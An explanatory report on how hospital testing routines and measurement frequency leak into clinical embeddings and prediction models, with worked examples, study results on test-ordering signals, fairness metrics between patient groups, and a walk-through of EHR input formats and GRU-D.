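# Hospital workflow and measurement frequency as confounders in clinical embeddings, and their effect on fairness between patient groups

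## What does a health record contain besides the patient's health?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's visits, orders, test results, diagnoses, drugs and notes, which a hospital keeps for care and billing. Researchers and companies also use these files to train models that estimate which patients will deteriorate on a ward, return to the hospital within a month, or die. Many such models work in two stages. A first model compresses the record into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred), and smaller models then predict outcomes from those numbers. An EHR foundation model is a first-stage model that developers train on many patients' records without a single target task, so that they can reuse its embeddings for many tasks.

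Nearly every entry in a health record exists because a person, or a rule that a person wrote, called for it, so the readings are not taken at fixed intervals. Staff test a patient more often when they are worried, but also when the hospital's protocol calls for frequent testing. Patients of different race, sex, age or insurance may also get different amounts of testing for the same disease. An embedding of the record can therefore encode the hospital's habits and the patient's social position as well as the illness. If it does, predictions made from it may fail more often for some groups than for others.

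### One blood test, from suspicion to stored row

Suppose a man had surgery three days ago. At nine in the evening, a nurse finds he has a temperature of 38.6 °C and a fast pulse. The doctor on call suspects an infection and orders a white blood cell count and a test for C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation. The record already reflects both his health and the staff's judgement, because a different nurse might not have taken his temperature at nine, and a different doctor might have waited until morning to order the tests.

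Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues (2022), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, divide the production of a laboratory result into ordering the test, handling the sample, analysing it, and processing the result. Drawing on long experience with data from one Dutch university hospital, in Utrecht, they find that every step introduces hidden patterns. At the ordering step, a decision not to test is also informative. If a patient has no CRP result, the value was most likely normal, because doctors seldom order the test without a fever or some other sign. But a missing test for shingles antibodies most likely means an abnormal value, because the rash was so obvious that nobody needed the test. Some orders hardly involve a doctor's judgement. An emergency department's protocol for suspected sepsis includes a fixed set of tests, and some laboratories automatically run a second test when the first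 result is outside its normal range.

If the doctor marks a blood test as urgent, someone draws the sample that night; otherwise, it waits for the morning round. Hospitals routinely collect blood early so that results are ready when the clinical team visits three or four hours later, as Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, while a patient with alarming signs may get a test at any hour. In a study of about 5.7 million blood draws from 79,347 hospital patients, staff took 38.9% of the samples between 4 and 6:59 a.m., according to ACP Hospitalist's *Most daily blood draws were collected during traditional sleep hours* (2023). If the draws had been spread evenly over the day, that share would have been 12.5%. The order form's default time was 6 a.m., which probably explains a good part of the peak.

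A laboratory result depends on the machine that analyses the sample as well as on the patient's blood. Overmars and colleagues report that their laboratory recalibrated its test for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in 2013. Average values were lower in the years that followed, which could happen even if no patient's kidney function had improved.

In MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records, each laboratory result is stored as a row in a table. According to the documentation page MIMIC's *labevents*, the row records the patient, the specimen, a code for the clinician who ordered the test, the time of the draw, the time the result became available, the value, the normal range, a flag for abnormal results, and whether the order was routine or urgent. It has no column for the suspicion that prompted the order. Overmars and colleagues note that laboratory order forms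 usually leave this out, whereas a request for an X-ray states the clinical question ("pneumonia?"). A model trained on such rows has to infer the reason for a test from its timing, its urgency and the clinician who ordered it.

### The healthcare process model

George Hripcsak and David Albers, medical informatics researchers at Columbia University, described this situation in general terms with their healthcare process model. In this model, a record always measures the patient's true state indirectly, through a recording process. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, illustrate the point with diabetes. The date on the diagnosis code is when a physician made the diagnosis, not when the disease began, and the billing code for the visit may reflect reimbursement rules more than the patient's reason for coming. They also object to treating such effects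 as noise, because the effects carry information. Agniel and colleagues later tested this claim with 272 laboratory tests in Boston.

Albers, Elhadad and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data*, describe the data as the product of two processes, the patient's physiology and the care that measures the patient and intervenes. Both processes are noisy and nonstationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour changes over time. They also change together, since people have many tests when they fall ill and few once they recover.

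How closely measurement frequency tracks health depends on the setting. Albers and colleagues studied glucose in comatose, tube-fed patients in a neurological intensive care unit, where staff measured it four to six times a day more or less regardless of how the patient was doing. Their other cohort was made up of regular visitors to an outpatient clinic, whose readings clustered around illness, visits and screening. The number of glucose readings therefore indicates little about health in the first cohort and a good deal in the second, although the database column has the same name in both.

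Some vocabulary follows from this. The measurement pattern is the set of facts about which tests and vital signs staff recorded, when and how often, regardless of the results. Measurement frequency, the number of recordings of a given quantity per unit of time, is one part of it. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, define two properties that a pattern may have:

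- **Informative presence:** whether a measurement exists at a given time carries information about the patient's health. One of their illustrative patients has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest. Another has none, because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a need to check.
- **Informative observation:** the timing, frequency or intensity of measurement carries information about how the patient's health is changing. Their example is a pair of intensive care patients, one of whom had many more glucose readings than the other, probably because that patient's glucose was higher and less stable.

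Sicker patients tend to have more data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and counted the days with laboratory results in the year before. They measured health by the class that an anaesthetist assigns before a procedure, which starts at 1 for healthy patients and rises with the severity of illness. The anaesthetist examines the patient and uses outside information as well as the record, so the class does not simply reflect how much data the record holds. Patients in class 4, whose disease was a constant threat to life, had an unadjusted average of 9.4 days with results, compared with 2.9 days for patients in class 1. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with results as those in class 1. The study excluded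 the more severe classes 5 and 6.

The count is not a reliable measure of severity. In the same data, patients whose main diagnosis belonged to pregnancy and childbirth averaged 6.3 days with results, while patients in class 3, who have severe systemic disease, averaged 5.7. This is very likely mainly because prenatal care involves a lot of blood tests.

### Why a value is missing

Statisticians classify missing values by what determines whether they are missing. Let X-obs stand for everything the data set contains about a patient and X-mis for the values it lacks.

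A value is *missing completely at random* if the chance that it is missing depends on neither X-obs nor X-mis. A dropped tube is a typical example. Overmars and colleagues describe a way to detect a similar accident. Doctors cannot order haemoglobin and haematocrit separately, so a record with only one of them suggests that a measurement failed.

A value is *missing at random* if the chance that it is missing depends only on the observed data, X-obs. The name is misleading, because the absence need not be random in the everyday sense. For example, if a laboratory measures the thyroid hormone free T4 only when another hormone, TSH, is outside its normal range, the recorded TSH fully explains why free T4 is missing.

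A value is *missing not at random* if the chance that it is missing depends on the missing values even after accounting for the observed ones. For example, a doctor thinks a patient looks well and orders no lactate test. The lactate would have been normal, and the doctor's impression is not recorded anywhere in the data.

Whether a value is missing at random depends on which data the analyst has, as well as on why the value is missing. If doctors skip the CRP test purely because a patient has no fever, the result is missing at random for an analyst who has the temperature chart, but missing not at random for one who has only the laboratory table. An analyst cannot tell which case applies from the recorded data alone, because that would require the missing values. Sisk and colleagues add that informative presence implies a missing-not-at-random process but differs from ordinary missingness,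 because nobody intended to collect the value. The blank appears only when an analyst arranges the record as a grid with a cell for each test at each hour.

### A causal diagram, and what "confounding" means

Kervezee and colleagues draw a small causal diagram in which the patient's health affects both the hour of a test and the outcome. To study fairness between groups, we need a larger diagram with six nodes: true illness, patient group, institution, measurement pattern, recorded values and outcome. The arrows between them are as follows.

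| Cause | Acts on | How |
|---|---|---|
| True illness | Measurement pattern, recorded values, outcome | An infected patient worries the staff, has an abnormal white cell count and may die |
| Patient group | True illness, institution, measurement pattern, outcome | Groups may differ in how much disease they have, which hospital they reach, how readily staff test them and what treatment follows |
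| Institution | Measurement pattern, recorded values, outcome | Hospitals differ in order forms, analysers and quality of care |
| Measurement pattern | Recorded values, outcome | Without a test there is no value, and an early test can bring early treatment |

"Patient group" covers race, sex, age and insurance. For race especially, the arrows stand mostly for circumstances and treatment rather than biology. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* names age, sex, socioeconomic status and access to care as influences on how complete a patient's data are, and notes that people who use more than one health system have gaps in their records at each. A model computes the embedding from the measurement pattern and the recorded values, so unless the model also receives the patient's group or hospital, information about them can reach the embedding only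 through these two inputs.

In epidemiology, a confounder of two variables is a common cause of both. In the diagram, illness, group and institution each affect both the measurement pattern and the outcome. Workflow, meaning the institution's routines and rules, is therefore a confounder in this sense. A model that predicts death from the number of blood tests picks up the effects of all three causes. In this report, "confounding" refers to the part of the association between the embedding and the outcome that runs through group or institution rather than illness.

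Measurement frequency confounds the relation between the recorded values and the outcome because it affects both. It can also distort patterns in the pooled values. Kervezee and colleagues describe how researchers saw a 24-hour rhythm in the glucose of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the rhythm to more frequent sampling of the sicker patients, and most of the effect disappeared when the analysts weighted readings by time.

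Confounding by workflow often does not matter to someone who only wants accurate predictions. Sisk and colleagues point out that a prediction model does not need to estimate causes correctly, and they recommend that developers consider using informative patterns, with a caution about settings where measurement protocols differ. But a confounded association predicts well only while it holds. It may stop holding when the workflow changes, and it may never have held equally for every group. Workflows can change quickly. *Evaluation of the Order SMARTT* (2020) describes a hospital that modified its ordering software to cut routine tests in stable patients and let them sleep. Routine draws per patient-day fell by 26.3%, from 4.68 to 3.45. A model that had learned to associate frequent draws with danger would have rated those patients as healthier after the update, even though their health had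 not changed.

The diagram also gives a way to separate three roles that a pattern can play:

- It is a **useful sign of severity** if, among patients of the same group in the same institution, it still differs between the more and the less ill.
- It is a **proxy for group** if, among equally ill patients in the same institution, it still differs between groups.
- It is an **artefact of the institution** if, among equally ill patients of the same group, it still differs between hospitals, or within one hospital before and after a change of routine.

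One pattern can meet all three conditions. The number of lactate tests a patient gets in a day is an example. Doctors repeat the test when they fear that a patient is getting worse, a sepsis protocol may require repeats whatever the doctor thinks, and a patient whose complaints the staff take less seriously may get two tests where another would get six. The Cambridge doctoral thesis *Clinical Presence* (2024), named after its term for this observation process, likewise finds that the process reflects a mixture of medical expertise, deterioration and social disparities. This mixture makes a remedy hard to design, because removing the test count from a model discards real information about severity, while keeping it preserves the influence of protocols and unequal treatment.

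### Measuring differences between groups

Whether a model treats groups unequally depends on how inequality is measured. A hypothetical model gives every patient either a 40% or a 2.5% risk of deterioration and flags those with the higher score. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom deteriorate. Staff test group B less, so the model has less data about its patients.

| | Flagged, deteriorated | Flagged, did not | Not flagged, deteriorated | Not flagged, did not |
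|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 120 | 20 | 780 |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 60 | 840 |

The *false-negative rate* is the share of deteriorating patients who were not flagged. It is 20 of 100 in group A and 60 of 100 in group B.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. For flagged patients, the predicted risk of 40% matches the observed rate in both groups (80 of 200 in group A and 40 of 100 in group B). For unflagged patients, the prediction is right in group A, where 20 of 800 (2.5%) deteriorated, but too low in group B, where 60 of 900 (6.7%) did.

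*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the model gives only two scores, AUROC is the average of the share of deteriorating patients who had a flag and the share of other patients who had none. This average is 0.83 for group A and 0.67 for group B.

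A *group gap* is the difference between two groups in one of these measures, and closing one gap does not necessarily close another. If the developers changed the lower score to 6.7% for group B, the model would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it would still flag the same patients and miss the same 60.

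## How well does the ordering of tests alone predict what happens to patients?

The measurement pattern can distort a model's predictions only if the pattern itself predicts outcomes. Researchers have tested whether it does by giving models the test orders, or just their timing, without the results, and these models are surprisingly accurate. It is less clear how much the orders add once a model also has the results, and some of the evidence conflicts.

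### One laboratory test at a time

Agniel and colleagues studied all 669,452 patients who had contact with either of two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, leaving out people over 89 and those of unknown age or sex. They considered 272 laboratory tests with numeric results, each given to at least 1,000 patients that year. For each patient and test, they picked one measurement at random and looked up the previous measurement of the same test, if there was one. The outcome was whether the record listed the patient as alive in July 2009, three years after the period ended. The data contained no dates of death, so follow-up was closer to four years for patients whose last visit came early in the period.

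The first experiment compared patients by whether they had each test, regardless of the result. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), survival differed between patients who had the test and those who did not, after adjustment for age, sex and race and with a significance threshold corrected for 272 comparisons. Having the test was associated with a higher chance of death for 211 tests, with some of the highest odds for blood gas tests. The other 22 were associated with a lower chance of death. They included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups, so a test order can also be a sign of good health.

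The second experiment compared how well a test's timing and its result predicted survival. For each test, one model received the value and any high or low flag, and another received the hour of the day, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. Both also received the patient's age, sex and race. For 210 of the tests, Agniel and colleagues could fit models that included a previous test. For 36 of these, neither timing nor result improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone. For 118 of the remaining 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

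The white blood cell count is an example. Judging by the result alone, patients with a normal count survived more often (94.3%) than those with a low count (86.7%) or a high one (87.9%), as one would expect. But the timing of the test can cancel or reverse this difference.

| Patients with a normal count | Survived | Patients with an abnormal count | Survived (low count / high count) |
|---|---|---|---|
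| Test at 4 a.m. | 85.4% | Test at 4 p.m. | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Test on a Sunday | 87.8% | Test on a Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% / 95.3% |

A normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. is a worse sign than an abnormal one at 4 p.m. because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Part of the effect arises because early-morning tests are much more likely than afternoon tests to come from patients already in hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that this difference in setting explained some, but not all, of the association between the hour of the test and survival.

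The figure of 118 out of 174 depends a good deal on repeat testing. When the models had only one measurement per patient, and therefore no interval between tests, the value or its flag was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or day for 118. When there was a previous test, the interval alone was the best predictor for 76 of 210 tests and the value for 56. Timing also predicted readmission within 30 days better than results did for 56 of 70 tests, but there the hour of the day mattered most often. Results predicted survival better than timing did for some tests, including lactate, troponin, albumin and haemoglobin.

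This design also puts the test results at a disadvantage, because a single sodium value describes one aspect of a patient's chemistry, whereas a sodium test at 4 a.m., a few hours after the last one, indicates that the patient is in hospital and that somebody may be worried. A realistic model would use all the results at once. Agniel and colleagues chose simple models to isolate the two kinds of information, not to predict survival accurately. They also point out that some quantities in the blood have a true daily rhythm, so the hour of a test can reflect a little biology as well as workflow.

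### Predictions from the hospital bill

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), a team that again included Kohane and Weber, asked how well a model could predict what happens to patients without any test results. They separated *clinician-initiated* data from routine orders and direct measurements of the body. Clinician-initiated data result from a clinician's decision, such as a prescription, a referral, a diagnosis, or a test that is not routine for that sort of patient. If a doctor orders a troponin test for chest pain, the order is clinician-initiated, but the troponin level is a direct measurement. An order for a blood count that everyone on the ward gets each morning is routine, but an order for the same test at 3 a.m. is probably clinician-initiated.

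The study used billing data for 42.9 million stays of more than one day in 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. A bill lists what the hospital did and used, but not laboratory results, vital signs or notes. The neural network learned an eight-number embedding for each of 36,089 kinds of charge, then processed each patient's charges from the first calendar day as a sequence. Its inputs also included demographic details and facts known at admission, such as the admitting doctor's specialty.

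The charge models had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for a long stay. An earlier benchmark, which used complete records from two hospitals, reached 0.95, 0.77 and 0.86. The charge models used far less data, averaging 120 features per encounter compared with 217,000 per patient for the benchmark, according to the team's account, *Behind the paper*.

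The gap in predicting death is considerable, although Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the two sets of AUROC scores close. If one patient who died is paired with one who survived, the charge model ranks the survivor as more likely to die in 11% of pairs, compared with 5% for the benchmark. The true gap may be smaller, because the benchmark had a full 24 hours of data, while the charge model had only half an hour for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. The charges also cover much more than tests. The sample bill for a heart attack patient includes heparin, aspirin, a diuretic and a room with heart monitoring. The charge model's score of 0.89 therefore measures how well the first day of care as a whole predicts death, with help from demographics and admission details that already captured most of the signal.

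In a further experiment, the team trained a model only on patients with heart attacks. It predicted their outcomes better than the general model did, even though the general model had learned from far more admissions. The team's explanation is that the same action means different things in different contexts. Heparin is standard after a heart attack, so the billing record becomes informative when it shows a departure from standard care, and a model needs the diagnosis to detect that.

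Suppose a doctor fears a dangerous condition, orders the test for it and gets a normal result. The doctor can rule the condition out, but a model that relies on the test having been ordered will keep rating the patient as high-risk until the doctor's next steps change the record. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a minimum. A model meant to guide individual decisions should first do better than one trained only on what clinicians did.

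The Epic Sepsis Model may have this problem. It is part of record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, by the company's own count, and it recalculates each hospital patient's risk every 20 minutes. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. This would be expected if the model depends on signs of clinicians' suspicion, but it doesn't prove that it does, because early sepsis has vague symptoms and any model may struggle to detect it.

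A model's apparent accuracy also depends on when its inputs entered the record. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used diagnosis codes to predict death in hospital for 180,640 patients in MIMIC and reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976. But hospitals assign these codes after discharge, and the most important ones included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, so the model's inputs largely revealed the outcome. A review of 92 studies that used MIMIC for predictions about the same admission found that 37 had used such codes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by using only charges from the first day.

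### Orders and results from the same admissions

A comparison in a 2026 preprint is cleaner because it uses the same patients for both kinds of data. It covers 305,732 admissions of 138,113 patients in MIMIC-IV. The researchers trained one model on laboratory and vital-sign values, a second on the pattern of test ordering, and a third on both. All three were sets of decision trees, and the researchers tested them on 45,805 admissions held back from training.

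| Outcome | AUROC, values | AUROC, ordering | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Sepsis | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.882 | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.705 | 0.702 | 0.705 |

For death and sepsis, the AUROC from the ordering pattern alone comes within 0.03 of the AUROC from the test values. Adding the ordering pattern to the values raises the AUROC by only 0.002. The gain is largest for kidney injury, at 0.006. Neither the ordering pattern nor the values predict readmission well.

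Whether ordering or values predict better depends partly on the type of model. With logistic regression, ordering did slightly better than values for sepsis (0.902 against 0.897). The level of detail in the ordering data mattered less. A neural network given the raw number of measurements in each four-hour block scored 0.006 higher than simple summaries of the pattern for death, and no higher for the other three outcomes. Simple measures of frequency therefore seem to capture most of the predictive information in the ordering pattern.

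Test orders could predict some diagnoses partly because the diagnoses themselves depend on what doctors order. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury mainly from a rise in creatinine, so a patient without repeat creatinine tests is unlikely to get the diagnosis. Research definitions of sepsis usually require that a doctor suspected an infection, and antibiotics count as evidence of this. The researchers therefore removed creatinine tests from the ordering data when predicting kidney injury, and antibiotic flags when predicting sepsis. The ordering model's AUROC fell from 0.835 to 0.833 for kidney injury and from 0.913 to 0.897 for sepsis.

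These small drops are only partly reassuring. Laboratories often measure creatinine in the same panel as sodium and potassium, so the number of sodium tests largely predicts the number of creatinine tests. Changing the inputs also leaves the labels unchanged, so an untested patient still counts as free of kidney injury. In the sepsis check, removing the antibiotic flags lowered the AUROC of the values model by 0.008, so that model must have included the flags too, and its inputs were not purely physiological.

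The preprint also reports results by patient group. For sepsis, the ordering model's AUROC was nearly the same for White (0.909), Black (0.906), Hispanic (0.910) and Asian patients (0.915). For death, it ranged from 0.888 for White patients to 0.925 for Black patients, with a wide margin of error for Hispanic patients, of whom only 29 died. When patients were grouped by insurance, the AUROC for death was 0.880 for Medicare, 0.919 for Medicaid and 0.922 for everyone else. The values model also did worst for Medicare patients, with 0.910 against 0.941 for Medicaid and 0.948 for everyone else. Age probably explains much of the gap, because Medicare mainly covers people over 65, and age helps a model less when nearly everyone in the group is old.

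These results don't show that the ordering model is fair, because AUROC compares patients only with others in the same group. If staff tested Black patients less at every level of illness, the model could score them all too low and still rank them correctly against each other. Detecting this would require comparing the groups' false-negative rates at a common threshold or checking calibration within each group.

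The ordering model predicted death about equally well for admissions at night (0.916) and during the day (0.901), so it does not merely pick up the hour of arrival. It also did well among patients with no documented chronic disease (0.912), which suggests that it does not merely pick up chronic disease. This second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because 84% of admissions were in that group and many of these patients probably had chronic diseases that the data missed. The data list diabetes for only 6.4% of admissions, which is very low for hospital patients with a median age of 61.

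### Why orders can predict well and add little

Ordering patterns alone reach 0.905 but add 0.002 when the values are available. Both results are possible because the decision to order a test can depend on an earlier value. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have a high lactate and 800 a normal one. Doctors repeat the test for 80% of the first group and 10% of the second.

| Lactate | Test repeated? | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
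|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| High | No | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Normal | Yes | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Normal | No | 720 | 18 | 2.5% |

Whether doctors repeated the test predicts death quite well on its own, with an AUROC of 0.71. Of the 240 patients with a repeat, 50 died (21%), compared with 30 of the other 760 (4%). Lactate alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, and adding the repeat doesn't improve it, because patients with the same lactate have the same risk of death whether or not doctors repeated the test.

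Information theory puts this in general form. Let Y be the outcome, R the results and O the orders, and let I stand for the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Then

I(Y; R, O) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; O | R).

The last term is the information the orders add once the results are known. It can be zero even when I(Y; O), the information in the orders alone, is large. In practice it is rarely exactly zero, because orders can also reflect a doctor's impression that nobody wrote down.

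The gain of 0.002 may also understate what ordering contributes. A table of values already shows part of the ordering pattern, since an empty cell means nobody measured the quantity. Averaging over all patients can also hide a larger benefit for those still waiting for results, because the order is the only information available for them.

A combined model can make substantial use of the orders even when they add little accuracy. The MIMIC-IV preprint divided the credit for its sepsis predictions among the inputs with Shapley values, a method that estimates how much each input moved a prediction. Ordering accounted for 18% to 41% of the credit, depending on the type of patient. Among patients with both abnormal values and heavy testing, its share was larger than that of the values (41% against 30%). When two inputs carry much the same information, training for accuracy alone does little to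 favour either, so the model can end up depending on the orders although it could do nearly as well without them. This dependence leads to errors where the amount of testing does not reflect how ill patients are, for example in a group that gets fewer tests. It does not by itself show that developers should remove the orders, because removal has its own drawbacks.

### A pre-registered test that did not confirm the suspicion

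Sepsis models would be of little use as warnings if they mostly tracked how intensively staff treat patients. One research team set out to test whether they do. It fixed its criteria in a plan registered on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on March 11, 2026, before it had access to any data. This matters because an analyst who chooses a threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that supports the favoured conclusion.

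The main analysis used 65,241 adult intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV and had four phases, each with its own threshold:

- **Definitions:** do three common definitions of sepsis pick out the same patients?
- **Removal:** how much accuracy does a model lose without the features that reflect intensity of care?
- **Care alone:** do those features by themselves reach an AUROC above 0.70?
- **Synthetic records:** how well can a model distinguish artificial records that match the real ones in intensity of care?

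None of the four phases confirmed the hypothesis. Biological features predicted sepsis with an AUROC of 0.901, and removing the care features lowered accuracy by only 0.003. The care features alone reached 0.660 with logistic regression, the model the team had planned to use. A more flexible model based on decision trees reached 0.729, which is above the threshold, but this doesn't count as confirmation because it was a sensitivity analysis. The higher score does suggest that some of the signal is nonlinear and that logistic regression missed it.

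This is good evidence against the strong claim that such models detect little except clinicians' behaviour. It is compatible with the preprint's results, because the removal phase measures how much care features add to biological ones, and in both studies they add almost nothing. Both studies used records from the same Boston hospital, so their agreement is not independent.

The scores for care or ordering alone differ much more, at 0.66 to 0.73 in one study and 0.91 in the preprint. The most likely reason is that the studies covered different patients. The preprint included all admissions, only 21% of which involved intensive care, and the number of tests largely separates the very ill from people in for a short stay. In intensive care, staff measure everybody often, so frequency is less useful for identifying who is in danger. The inputs also differed, because the preprint's ordering model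 included antibiotic flags.

The team then repeated the analysis on three other datasets as an exploratory step. In eICU, which covers 136,864 intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals, removing the care features lowered the AUROC by 0.076, compared with 0.003 in Boston. The researchers suggest that their negative result may hold only for academic hospitals with very sick patients. The larger drop in eICU could also reflect differences between hospitals. In data from many hospitals, the intensity of care partly identifies the hospital, and hospitals differ in how much sepsis they have and how they record it. A model could gain accuracy from these differences without learning anything about an individual patient. The published figures do not show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for anyone who trains a model on pooled data.

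The team considers another finding more robust. In all four datasets, clinical definitions of sepsis and US regulators' administrative definition identified quite different patients. On average, about 32% of the patients who met either definition met both in the Boston data, and about 20% did in the data from many hospitals. How much a sepsis model appears to rely on workflow may therefore depend on which definition was used to label the patients.

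### Counting visits in cancer care

These studies of hospital stays mostly predict events days or weeks away. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, looked two years ahead. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. Given 10 to 30 days of results, it predicted which of 162 complications would newly appear in the record.

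To limit the influence of test ordering, the team kept only 39 routine tests, averaged repeat tests from the same day, and used another model to fill in every missing value. The predictor could therefore see how many days had measurements and how far apart they were, but not which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day. The team also argues that fixed panels weaken the link between ordering a test and suspecting a problem. A sodium value usually exists because someone ordered a whole metabolic panel, not because anyone was worried about sodium.

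A remaining problem is that blood tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the work-up that leads to it. Excluding events in the first 90 days after the test window left accuracy for death unchanged at about 0.70 but lowered the AUROC for bacterial infections by 0.062. Some of that drop came from losing patients with repeated infections, so the work-up can explain only part of it.

Lübberstedt and colleagues built a model that used only the counts and time span of the measurements. Its average AUROC was 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. They also shuffled which test fed which input of the full model, keeping the overall intensity of testing the same, and its average AUROC fell to 0.57. They conclude that the predictions depend on the identity and values of the tests rather than on the ordering of tests.

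The shuffling shows that the trained model depends on the actual values. But it is a poor measure of how much the ordering pattern contributes, because it gives the model misleading numbers, such as a potassium level in place of a platelet count, which can spoil a prediction that testing intensity would have got right. The counts-only model is a better measure. Its score is almost two-thirds of the way from guessing (0.5) to the full model (0.734), even though the team designed the data to keep the influence of ordering small.

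## How does the pattern of measurement get into an embedding?

The measurement pattern can end up in an embedding only if the model's input contains it and training favours a model that keeps it. Both conditions usually hold, even in some models whose designers tried to leave the pattern out.

Two hypothetical patients, A and B, have identical physiology, including a potassium level that stays at 5.0 millimoles per litre, near the top of the normal range, all day. The protocol on A's ward calls for a potassium test every four hours, so staff test A six times that day, starting at midnight. B's ward has no such protocol, and staff test B only once, at midnight. Every test gives a result of 5.0.

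### The same day in four formats

Developers commonly use one of four input formats, and the two patients differ in all of them.

| Input format | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Code counts | Potassium: 6 | Potassium: 1 |
| One token per event | Six potassium tokens, four hours apart | One potassium token |
| Values with missingness indicators and time gaps, at 8 p.m. | Value 5.0, indicator 1, gap of 4 hours | No value, indicator 0, gap of 20 hours |
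| Text for a language model | "Potassium: 5.0, 5.0, 5.0" | "Potassium: 5.0" |

**Code counts** are the simplest format. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, sort diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and count the entries in each, once for the past year and once for all earlier time. For a category g and a time window w, the count is

n(g, w) = the number of entries whose code belongs to g and whose date falls in w.

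Their version leaves out laboratory tests, but its counts also depend on how often a condition is recorded. A patient whose doctor records high blood pressure at six visits has a count of six, while a patient with the same blood pressure and one visit has a count of one.

Such counts predict well. Gao and colleagues compared them with embeddings from CLMBR, an EHR foundation model, and with language-model summaries of the record. They used eight prediction tasks from EHRSHOT, a public benchmark built on Stanford records. When each patient contributed only their earliest label, the counts had the best AUROC on five tasks, the summaries on three and CLMBR on none. Frequent contact with health services was among the strongest predictors of a long hospital stay. The comparison does not separate how often a code appears from which codes appear, so it can't show how much of the accuracy comes from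 frequency.

**Event sequences** keep the order of entries. Each entry becomes a token, a unit of input like a word in a sentence, and a transformer turns the sequence into an embedding. Patient A's day becomes six tokens and patient B's becomes one. Six tokens with six time stamps affect the network's calculations differently from one, so the network doesn't need an explicit count.

**Values with indicators and gaps** place the record on a grid of times and tests. A missingness indicator is a yes/no input for whether a value was recorded, and the gap is the time since the same quantity was last measured. Developers who use this format deliberately give the model the measurement pattern.

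A general-purpose language model can produce the embedding if the patient's record is written out as text. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful EHR Encoders*, wrote out records under headings such as vital signs and laboratory results. For each of 24 common quantities, they listed up to three recent values, or "No recent data" if there were none. The limit of three hides part of the measurement pattern, since a patient with six potassium tests looks the same as one with three. But the text also lists past visits with their dates and durations, which restores much of the information about use of care. The text was limited to 4,096 tokens, with the latest visits first, so it may omit more of the older history for patients with many recent entries.

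### GRU-D and the fading of old values

*Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced GRU-D, one of the first networks designed around the measurement pattern. In MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, how often a variable was missing correlated with death and with the patient's diagnoses, and GRU-D was meant to use this. It reads the record one time step at a time and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the record so far. The final hidden state can serve as an embedding of the patient.

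When a value is missing, GRU-D estimates it from the last measurement and the average over all patients in the training data:

estimate = g × last value + (1 − g) × mean, where g = exp(−max(0, w × gap + b)).

The network learns w and b for each variable during training. The weight g lies between 0 and 1, and when w is positive, g shrinks as the gap grows. The network therefore gives a recent measurement a large weight and shifts toward the mean as the measurement gets older.

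Suppose the mean potassium is 4.0, w is 0.1 per hour and b is 0. Four hours after a measurement of 5.0, g is exp(−0.4), about 0.67, and the estimate is 0.67 × 5.0 + 0.33 × 4.0, about 4.67. After 20 hours, g is exp(−2), about 0.135, and the estimate is about 4.14. At 8 p.m., both patients have a true potassium of 5.0, but GRU-D uses 5.0 for patient A, who has just had a test, and 4.14 for patient B.

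Che and colleagues justify the formula by the body's tendency to return to a normal state. That is a reasonable guess when doctors stopped testing because the patient was well, but if they stopped for some other reason, the formula makes an abnormal value look more and more normal.

GRU-D also feeds the pattern into the hidden state more directly. It takes the missingness indicators as inputs at every step, and it shrinks the previous hidden state by a factor that depends on the gaps of all the variables. The two patients would therefore end the day with different embeddings even if the potassium estimate for patient B were exactly right.

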